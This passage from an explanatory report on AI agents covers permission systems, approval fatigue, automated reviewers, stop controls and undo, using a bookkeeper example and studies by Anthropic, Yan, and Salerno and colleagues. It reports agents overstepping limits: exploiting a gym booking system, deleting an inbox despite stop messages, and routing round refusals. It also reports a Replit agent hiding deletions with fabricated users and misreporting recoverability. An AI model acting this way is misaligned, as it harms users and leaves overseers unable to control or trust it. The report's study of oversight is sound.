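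She can prevent many conflicts by giving each standing instruction a scope and an end date. "Don't remind Mr Hale before 31 October 2026, even if I ask you to remind everyone" settles what the agent should do on Friday. It also expires, so he can be reminded again if he breaks his promise, whereas "never" would exempt him for years after everyone had forgotten why. The agent could help by telling her which standing instructions it applied, for example that it left out Mr Hale because of her note.

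An agent may also fail to use a fact it has. Mint describes a woman in New York whose agent booked her a dinner on an evening when she had other plans, although it had that information. She had to have it cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. If forgetting a fact could be expensive, it is worth repeating that fact in the message that assigns the job.

### Who should carry the burden of clarity

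TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes a limit that its writer decided to add to all his prompts after the gym case. Under this limit, the agent must use only the options open to an ordinary user, must not exploit vulnerabilities or alter other people's bookings, and must ask before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this won't solve the wider problem. The limit would have covered the gym case but might not have covered the bank balances, because any ordinary user can post a message.

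ASD also leaves much of the responsibility to users. It advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review what they do. This advice makes an unclear instruction less dangerous, but it doesn't help users write a clearer one. It would also rule out the bookkeeper's Friday job.

Users have to supply the facts that only they know, such as Mr Hale's promise. But nearly everyone wants an agent not to break into a booking system, and a developer can build that rule in once. If a million users each had to spend a minute typing it, they would need almost 17,000 hours in total, and many would forget. Even Andrew, who works in the AI industry according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, apparently hadn't thought to rule it out.

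Such defaults won't suit everyone. A security tester, for example, may want an agent to look for the kind of flaw it found at the gym. It seems fair to ask the tester to say so, because people know when their wishes are unusual but rarely think to state ordinary ones.

Developers could also have agents ask more questions, but they have a commercial reason to limit them. The Indian Express cites research suggesting that people are most willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy, because an agent with too little seems less useful. It also describes a study of Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025, in which 55 per cent of the requests that used its agent were for personal use. Comet's early users may not be typical, but people who use agents at home generally have no employer to write standing instructions for them.

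Responsibility in the bank-balance case looks shared. Only Mac knew which group he meant, but a developer could have the agent check for similar group names before it posts and, if it finds any, ask which one the user means. The team behind Mac's agent told him they had fixed the problem, so they seem to have accepted at least part of the responsibility.

At the gym, the company that made the booking software was also partly responsible, because its system let one customer cancel another's place. A clearer instruction from Andrew might have protected the stranger on the waiting list, but a proper check in the booking system would have done so whatever he typed.

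## Permissions and approvals

The harness, the software that runs the agent, enforces permissions, so they don't depend on how the agent interprets the user's words. A user therefore has to distinguish between what she asked for, what the agent is permitted to do and what actually happens.

| What the bookkeeper asked | What the agent may do | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave Mr Hale out | Email any customer | Her instruction drops out of the context and he gets a reminder |
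| Pay the hinge supplier's £480 bill | Pay known suppliers up to £1,000 at a time | It pays the bill twice |
| Check with me before you pay the £1,400 worktop bill | Pay known suppliers up to £1,000 at a time | It makes two payments of £700 without asking |

The agent stays within its permissions in every row. Each half of the worktop payment is within the £1,000 limit, but the limit doesn't achieve what she set it for. A limit on the weekly total would have served her better.

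### An instruction is not a barrier

A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses her case to show that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. The agent was able to delete mail, and only her instruction restrained it from doing so without her approval. If the harness had required approval for every deletion, the agent would have had to wait even if it ignored her instruction.

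METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a database of incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. It held 44 incidents by May 2026, according to Mint. We can't work out a rate from these incidents or from the ones that users reported on X.

Agents can also overreach without breaking any rule. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but hadn't been asked to do.

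Refusing a request may achieve less than the user expects. Another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a fault. After a while Codex stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee suspected it had found a way round the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for another route, which is often what the user wants. But a refusal normally covers one action, while the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. If the bookkeeper refuses a payment to a supplier's new account number, the agent might pay the old account instead. She may be happy with that, or she may have wanted to ring the supplier before any payment was made.

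### Permissions that users misread

In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard belonging to Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised that he had set the permission to "Always", Mint reports. He had thought Muse would still ask him to approve offers. Meta replied that Muse hadn't breached any privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

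The permission apparently worked as Meta designed it, but the user still didn't know what he had permitted. "Always" describes how long a permission lasts, but not what it covers. Someone tired of confirming messages to buyers could easily choose it without thinking of a sale or a home address. A label such as "Accept offers and share your pickup address without asking again" would have mentioned both.

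Programmers also grant more permission than they need, though some of them probably know it. Claude Code lets users write standing rules about which commands it may run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Anthropic says 5 per cent allow any command at all, and another 43 per cent have rules such as "allow anything that runs in Python", which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. A script in the Python programming language can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a user who only wanted to stop the prompts about one small script has permitted that as well.

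### How a wish becomes a rule

Suppose the bookkeeper wants the agent to ask before it pays anyone new. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. They describe three stages between a user's wish like this one and a blocked action: specification, derivation and enforcement.

| Step | What it settles | Some of the options, from least user control to most | How it could fail the bookkeeper |
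| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | How she states her policy | No way to state it; plain language; a menu of fixed choices; structured rules; program code | The menu has one setting for all payments |
| Derivation | How the harness turns her statement into an internal rule | A model predicts the rule; a model translates her words; ordinary software translates them; the harness uses her rule exactly as written | A model takes "anyone new" to mean new suppliers, and leaves out a known supplier's new account |
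| Enforcement | What checks each action against the rule | Nothing but the agent's own compliance; a second model; ordinary software; the user | A second model decides the payment is close enough to what she asked for |

An error at any step can undo good work at the others. For example, if a model mistranslates a user's rule, a system that enforces rules perfectly will still enforce the wrong one.

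Most of the 21 proposals pursued one or two of three aims. Twelve tried to save the user effort, for example by accepting plain language or predicting the policy from the user's request. Eleven based their rules on formal methods, which can state precisely what a rule covers. Twelve enforced rules deterministically, meaning that the same action always gets the same answer under the same rule. None fully achieved all three aims, which are hard to combine because plain language is the easiest form for users to write in and the hardest for ordinary software to apply. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

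Michael and Roesner count asking the user as deterministic enforcement. That is a fair description of the software, which waits for an answer and obeys it, but the user may answer the same request differently in the late afternoon than she did in the morning.

The commercial agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, as they stood in May and June 2026. Michael and Roesner found that these products tended towards two extremes. At one, users have a lot of control but must answer many prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, required approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. At the other, users answer few prompts but have little control and can see little of how the product decides. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote machine, they couldn't set any permissions, and the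 agent opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

Some settings also didn't work as labeled. Claude let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking when that action was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic about it in July. An unapproved draft does little harm, but a user who relies on the label can't tell which other actions might skip the prompt. In Claude Cowork, reopening an old session restored its permission to use a folder, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. These products change quickly, and outsiders can't inspect their code, so some of these faults may already be gone.

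### Why people stop reading the prompts

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Respondents could select several answers, and 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee said that careful reading defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

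These practitioners had sensible ideas about which requests deserve attention. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access, although an agent can do harm with what it reads, as with the bank balances in the team chat. Two-thirds were less willing to grant access if the request didn't fit the task. The bookkeeper's job begins with access to email or other personal information, which 58.9 per cent said they would never give an agent.

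Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many prompts, can undermine these good intentions. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing that the requests were always similar. Others approved requests without much thought when they had a deadline. If this is common, a long record of approvals is poor evidence of what a user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating such a record as a settled preference.

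Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve that many if 97 in 100 requests were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be right, but people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and they have less to disagree with in a routine command. Finding out whether people read the prompts would require including a bad one and seeing whether they reject it.

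### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

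Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

| Who caught the command | Number of commands | Share of 1,053 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated reviewer | 937 | 89.0% |
| Reviewer only | 800 | 76.0% |
| Testers only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Either or both | 943 | 89.6% |

Adding the testers to the reviewer raises the catch rate by barely half a percentage point. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, so those commands seem to have been harder for people as well. The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Part of this decline could be because people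 who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up a larger share of the testers late in a session.

There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent to everyone. Anthropic ran the study, sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so none of their own projects were at risk. A programmer about to delete her own database might check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they had no customer waiting. The commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind the reviewer is meant to block.

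The reviewer did less well on actions from real work, though still fairly well. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier, undated Anthropic post, reports a test on 52 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

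Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In the report's earlier calculation, handing over the job saved the user $20 but carried a 2 per cent chance of a harmful action that would cost her $5,000. The table applies these rates to that calculation, assuming no other safeguards and, generously, that rates from programming hold for her job.

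| Who checks the actions | Share missed | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100% | $100 |
| A person, at the testers' rate | 86% | $86 |
| The reviewer, at its rate on real overreach | 17% | $17 |
| The reviewer, at its rate on planted commands | 11% | $11 |
| The reviewer and a person, on planted commands | 10% | $10 |

On these figures, approving every action by hand falls far short of making the job worth handing over, while using the reviewer alone makes it barely worthwhile. If the reviewer's miss rate were 30 per cent, the top of the plausible range, the expected loss would be $30 and the job would no longer be worth handing over.

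Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on Pro, Max and Team plans. The published tests cover programming, where much of the work is on files the user can restore. People who use agents for correspondence and payments will have the same kind of reviewer, but there is much less evidence of how well it works for those tasks.

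### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid both repeated prompts and reliance on a model's judgement by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, tested whether this protects people better. None of the 113 participants worked in software. Of the agent's 18 actions during a simulated day, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

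The people with their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 39.6 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent under model review and 59.6 per cent when every action needed approval. Only the difference between using their own rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The reason is mostly the rules they chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so they still had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The table gives the share of prompts that people approved for each action. The last column includes only people whose rule was "ask".

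| Unrequested action | Approving every action | Model review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
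| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Yan can't say why people with their own rules approved so much more. They may have felt they had already taken care of safety. The strictest people saw fewer prompts because they had chosen "never", but this doesn't fully explain the difference. The overall blocking rate includes everything that "never" stopped, and it was still the lowest of the three.

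In the model-review group, the model passed only ten actions to participants for approval instead of 18, including all seven that nobody had requested. Participants still approved nearly half of those seven. A good reviewer model therefore offers limited protection if people approve the actions it flags anyway. The prompts described each action neutrally. A line such as "This wasn't part of your request" might have changed some answers, but the study didn't test that.

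An approved action may not be overreach if the agent has anticipated what the user wants, as when a user is glad to have travel insurance. That seems right for the call to the airport, which hardly anyone minded. It is less convincing for actions that people had ruled out in a questionnaire before the day began. Participants with their own rules approved 24 of the 56 such actions they saw in prompts.

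Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because participants couldn't have known when they set the rule that "never" would block both attempts to read private information without interfering with the tasks. In other categories, "never" did block some necessary actions. With four broad categories, people had to choose between setting rules that were too blunt and making a decision later. The rules didn't reliably save time, taking 129 seconds in total compared with 142 for approving everything. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a permission system works.

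The study has the usual limitation that nobody's money or mail was at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the own-rules group after the random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 people in the group.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people won't make decisions in advance, software might learn to make them on their behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether an assistant should share specific pieces of their data with specific tools, such as a tax number with a tax program. Their system then predicted each person's other answers from their earlier answers, some personal details and the choices of similar people.

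The system got 85.1 per cent of the answers right. Always sharing would have scored 69 per cent, because that was the proportion of "always share" answers in the test. By the skill formula used earlier for users' predictions, the system scores about 0.51, roughly halfway between always sharing and a perfect score. With no record of a person's earlier answers, it got 66.9 per cent right, slightly worse than always sharing. With answers to one to four earlier questions, it got 77.7 per cent right.

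The system's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It would have shared about 15 per cent of the items that people had said never to share. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time, but those were about a quarter of all requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. It did badly on some of the most sensitive data, including payment details, where it was right 59 per cent of the time. Its errors there were mostly refusals where the person would have agreed, which is the safer mistake. Wu and colleagues also left out every answer in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Yan's participants mostly chose to be asked, so the test may have excluded the decisions that are hardest to predict.

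A system that predicted people's choices perfectly would still repeat their mistakes. At some point, 97 per cent of the participants shared data that the task didn't require. When the assistant wrongly listed an item as necessary and participants believed it, they shared the item 78 per cent of the time. Salerno and colleagues also describe users approving requests out of fatigue, so a system trained on past approvals could learn to approve requests because its user had stopped reading them. Yan suggests that an agent could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. This partly answers the objection, because the user sees the pattern and decides once. Wu and colleagues also want users to be able to correct the system and withdraw permissions, and they describe the system as a proof of concept.

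### Whether automated review replaces understanding

There is a strong case for relying on a reviewer when the danger looks the same to everyone, such as a wiped disk or a published password. Claude Code's reviewer comes with more than twenty rules, so it works for someone who has never written one. The people it replaces were not reviewing commands well. A user who can't read a command gains nothing from being asked about it fifty times, and in Anthropic's experiment even professional testers caught almost nothing that the reviewer missed.

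The reviewer still depends on the user's messages to work out what she authorised. Anthropic says it gives the reviewer only those messages and the agent's requested actions. It withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this, since the job could belong to someone else.

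In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but took something the user had said as consent to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, doesn't mention overwriting the project's history. So a vague instruction can mislead the agent, and the reviewer can then mistake the same instruction for permission. "Sort out the overdue invoices" might be taken as consent to write one off.

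A reviewer also has to be told which places and people to trust. By default, Claude Code's reviewer trusts only the project the user is working on. That suits a programmer, whose work mostly stays within the project. The bookkeeper's work consists of sending money and messages to outsiders, so a reviewer that strict would block most of her Friday work. She would have to tell it that the firm's customers, who include Mr Hale, are acceptable recipients. Unless she has also written down his promise where the reviewer will see it, the reviewer can't distinguish a reminder to him from the others.

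With automated review, users therefore no longer need to understand single technical steps, which most never understood anyway, but they still need to foresee what kinds of action the agent may take. They do this when they write the instruction and set the rules, making a few decisions with time to think instead of hundreds in the middle of other work. This is probably an improvement for most people. However, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, and Yan's results suggest that many will put off the few decisions they are given.

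Narrower rules would make it easier to decide in advance. The bookkeeper might write these:

| Action | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Pay a bill into an account the firm has used before, up to £1,000 per bill and £3,000 a week | Allow |
| Pay into a new account | Ask |
| Pay a supplier the same amount twice within 60 days | Ask |
| Send a first reminder, once per invoice | Allow |
| Write to Mr Hale before 31 October | Never |
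| Open the archive | Never |

Ordinary software could enforce all six rules by comparing account numbers, amounts, addresses and dates, so there would be no model to misinterpret what she meant. She might see one or two prompts on a normal Friday instead of forty, each about something unusual. She may not find a product that accepts such rules, because the five agents that Michael and Roesner tried offered at most a menu of fixed choices. She could write the rule about repeated amounts only because she knew that the hinge supplier sends bills twice and that the agent might pay both.

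## How to stop, redirect and undo

Even narrow rules allow some wrong actions. Suppose the bookkeeper's rules allow first reminders, and she sees one go to Mrs Lund, whose kitchen the firm hasn't finished. Thirty more reminders are waiting, a second agent is looking up addresses for the next batch, and the bookkeeper has only a "Stop" button. She might want it to do any of five things.

### Five acts behind one button

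Pausing holds the work so it can resume later, and stopping ends the job. Redirecting keeps the job going with a different goal or method. Undoing reverses what the agent has already done, and correcting for the future changes how it handles later jobs. The table lists proposals for what each act should do and doesn't describe any particular product.

| Act | Action in progress | Queued actions | Subordinate agents | Context |
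| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Halts at the next safe point | Wait | Pause too | Stays as it is |
| Stop | Halts at the next safe point | The harness deletes them | Stop too, along with any background programs | Stays as a record, but nothing resumes without the user |
| Redirect | Halts if it conflicts with the new instruction | The harness drops those that conflict | Get the new instruction, or stop | Gains the new instruction, marked as replacing the old one |
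| Undo | Halts, so that it doesn't add to the damage | Wait until the user has seen the result | Pause, and the harness reverses their actions too | Gains a list of what the undo did and didn't reverse |
| Correct for the future | Carries on, unless the new rule forbids it | Carry on, with the same exception | Get the new rule | Gains the rule, which the harness also stores elsewhere |

Stopping at "the next safe point" matters most for payments. If the harness kills a payment request after the bank has received it but before the bank replies, the bookkeeper won't know whether the payment went through. Waiting two seconds for the reply would avoid this.

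Products don't always separate these acts clearly. According to *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a help page for OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, a message sent during a job normally steers the agent the next time the model runs. Under other settings, the message waits until the job ends, or aborts the job and starts a new one. So "Only the ones over 30 days late" could redirect the current job or do nothing until it is over. Stopping OpenClaw doesn't necessarily end a program it started in the background; the user has to ask the agent to end it. Users can also misread labels, like the novices who misread "Take Over".

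### The inbox case

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described how her OpenClaw agent ignored the instruction to "confirm before acting" in a February 2026 account reproduced by Willison (2026). She had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. TechBriefly (2026) reports that this worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails in bulk.

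Yue's screenshot shows her trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

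Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction was left out of the summary. This is plausible, and would explain why the problem didn't appear in her test inbox, which was too small to fill the context, but nobody has confirmed it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an unsigned account of the case, notes that there are no public session logs and no post-mortem from the developers. It adds that Yue had also encouraged the agent to be proactive, so another instruction may have overridden the one to wait.

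Compaction could explain why the deletions started, but it doesn't explain well why they continued, because Yue's messages to stop were new. The code suggests a simpler reason, which is that the harness didn't recognise those messages as commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made shortly afterwards, shows that the harness had recognised only the command "/stop" and six single words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and the word had to be the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, so if she was using the earlier version, the harness passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary chat, though "stop" by itself would probably have worked.

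The developers quickly added more phrases. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that". But users still have to use a listed phrase, and "Stop deleting my email" isn't one. The help page no longer lists "wait", so someone who learned that word in February may find it no longer works. The added phrases can also stop more than the user intends. Someone who types "do not do that" about one email will now end the whole job.

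### Why the model shouldn't have to read the message

A model receives new text only when the harness runs it again. If the agent has started a command that deletes inbox messages in a loop, the model may not receive the user's instruction to stop until the loop finishes, however clearly she words it. Her instruction is then a few words in a context full of text about clearing the inbox. She is also most likely to need the stop control when the model is already failing to follow instructions.

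A stop control should act on the harness by cancelling the running command, clearing the queue and cutting off the agent's tools before the model runs again. It should work from a phone and report facts the harness can verify, such as "Stopped at 6:01. 112 messages deleted. Nothing is still running."

Users also need a second way to stop the agent in case the harness fails. The bookkeeper could withdraw the agent's access in her mailbox's own settings. She should try both methods while the agent does a harmless job, such as listing old emails, before she connects the payment account.

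### What forty seconds cost

Suppose an agent deletes five messages a second and its user takes 40 seconds to notice, understand what is happening, find the control and stop it. She loses 5 × 40 = 200 messages. If deleting only moves messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, she can restore them all within that time.

| Situation | Messages lost |
| --- | --- |
| She stops it after 40 seconds | 200 |
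| She stops it after 10 seconds | 50 |
| She is at lunch for an hour | 18,000 |
| The harness allows one deletion every two seconds, and she stops it after 40 seconds | 20 |
| The harness pauses the agent after 25 deletions | 25, even if she is at lunch |
| Deleted messages go to a 30-day bin | None, if she restores them in time and the agent can't empty the bin |

Reacting faster helps only if the user is there, while the pause and the bin protect her when she is away. The commands in Yue's screenshot referred to trashing messages, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover hers.

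Users shouldn't rely on an agent to tell them whether they can undo something. Huang describes an investor who was building software with an agent from Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up four thousand users to cover the damage. When he asked whether he could recover the data, it wrongly said no. If he had believed it, he might have lost the records for good.

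### When undo is impossible

Nobody can unsend a message that someone has read, so the bookkeeper can apologise to Mrs Lund for the reminder but can't take it back. A settled payment comes back only if the recipient or a bank returns it. An agent may also be unable to restore what it took from other people, such as the stranger's place on the gym's waiting list. Undoing a mistake can also cause new damage. If the bookkeeper restores Monday's copy of the customer list to remove one mistake, she loses the corrections she made on Tuesday.

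For actions like these, the harness can add a delay or a draft stage before the action becomes irreversible. A delayed email goes out unless the user stops it, while a draft stays unsent until she sends it. A delay protects her only if she looks in time, so holding emails for ten minutes doesn't help while she is at lunch. Holding all first reminders until four o'clock, when she checks the list, would have let her catch the one to Mrs Lund. Final demands are rarer and do more harm, so they should stay as drafts. Payments could wait until the end of the day, as long as none is due sooner.

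Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action, and how. Irreversible actions could then carry stronger warnings or need a second confirmation. A prompt could say "Moves 40 emails to the bin, where you can restore them for 30 days" or "Sends 40 emails. You can't take them back."

### Whether experienced users really monitor

A stop button also helps only if people use it. The main evidence on how often they do is still Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Experienced users approved actions by hand less often than newcomers but interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic interpreted this pattern as a shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent.

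Anthropic's footnotes include possible explanations besides approval fatigue and the loss of dissatisfied users. Experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more input from them. Newcomers may have approved actions one by one simply because Claude Code required it by default at the time. Anthropic adds that the same change may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where work is harder to test than software.

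A Claude model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90 per cent of turns. If they interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they do so to supply context or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns.

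A low rate could mean that the agent rarely needs correcting or that people miss its mistakes, and the study doesn't show which. The typical turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, so someone who took 40 seconds to react would stop it just before it ended. Watching matters more in the longest turns. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes, and few people would watch for that long.

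Interviews give a less flattering picture of monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight:

| Form of oversight | What the developers did |
| --- | --- |
| A priori control | Set limits and standing instructions before handing over a task |
| Co-planning | Worked out a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces |
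| Real-time monitoring | Watched the agent's logs or displayed reasoning, and stepped in |
| Post hoc review | Checked and corrected the finished work |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at the displayed reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they noticed trouble, it was often from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One reported that redirecting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Restarting a small task throws away little work.

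When the developers reviewed an agent's work afterwards, they felt they had to check everything again each time it fixed a mistake, in case the fix had changed something else. Several saved time by relying on the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, so they would have missed any step where it departed from the plan.

Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, so these habits may not be typical. In the later survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Both findings can be true, because someone can stop an agent that is obviously stuck without having followed its work. Some of the interruptions in Anthropic's data could be of this kind too. "Monitoring" may therefore be too strong a word for what many experienced users do.

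### Checking partway through

An agent can also pause and ask the user to check its work, so that she doesn't have to watch for the right moment. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first observed eight people using three commercial agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When they noticed a mistake, they typically went through the agent's steps from the beginning to locate it, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest.

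The researchers used this pattern to calculate when an agent should ask the user to check its work. Each check takes up the user's time, but with fewer checks the agent has more work to redo after an error. Suppose a task has 16 steps of ten seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If she also checks after step 4, it has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 15 instead, the agent has to redo two steps with or without the earlier check, so that check doesn't save any work.

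Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised agents that were shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The checks along the way cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, from 265 to 229 seconds. Time fell by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5 per cent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred having checks along the way, and 77 per cent disagreed that these checks disrupted the work.

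The study's conditions favoured frequent checking. The researchers planted errors in six of the seven trials, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5 to 93 per cent of the time, which gives it about a one-in-three chance of completing a whole task without a mistake. More accurate agents would need fewer checks, and checking would save less time. When participants clicked on the first wrong step, the agent redid everything from there, whereas the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found corrections less reliable. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would start approving checks without reading them, as they do with approval prompts.

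The schedule is also based only on time. Replacing a wrong item in a shopping basket takes a few seconds, but sending a final demand to the wrong customer could lose the firm a client. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time to the model and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the bookkeeper, the best time to check is probably after the agent has chosen whom to remind and before it sends anything.

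### Refusing an action or ruling out an approach

When a user refuses an action at a check or a prompt, the scope of the refusal needs to be clear to the agent. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding anything that requires the password. If only reading the file is forbidden, the agent could still look for the password elsewhere.

Suppose the bookkeeper refuses to let her agent upload the firm's customer list to a website that tidies spreadsheets. Her refusal could mean any of three things.

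| What she rules out | How she could say it | What the agent may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This action | Don't upload the list to that site. | Upload it to another site |
| This method | Don't upload the list to any website. | Email it to an outside service |
| This result | Don't let customers' details leave the firm's own systems. | Tidy the list on her computer |

She probably means the last of these, but a prompt that offers only "allow" and "refuse" records the first. The harness could let her choose which she means whenever she refuses something. Taken literally, though, the widest version would also block reminders, because they send a customer's details outside the firm. She would have to add an exception for sending customers their own details.

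### Turning a correction into a rule

When a user wants a correction to last, the agent has the same problem of working out how widely it applies. In an invented example, the bookkeeper stops the next reminder to Mrs Lund and tells the agent not to do that again. Her correction fits several rules, and the agent can't tell from one example which she means. It could test each rule on past work. The agent sent 40 reminders in September, and she would have stopped three because the kitchens weren't finished.

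| Candidate rule | September reminders it would have blocked | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't remind Mrs Lund | 1 | It misses the other two unfinished kitchens |
| Don't remind customers whose kitchens the calendar shows as unfinished | 3 | It depends on an up-to-date calendar |
| Don't remind customers who owe more than £5,000 | 14 | It blocks 11 reminders that should have gone out |

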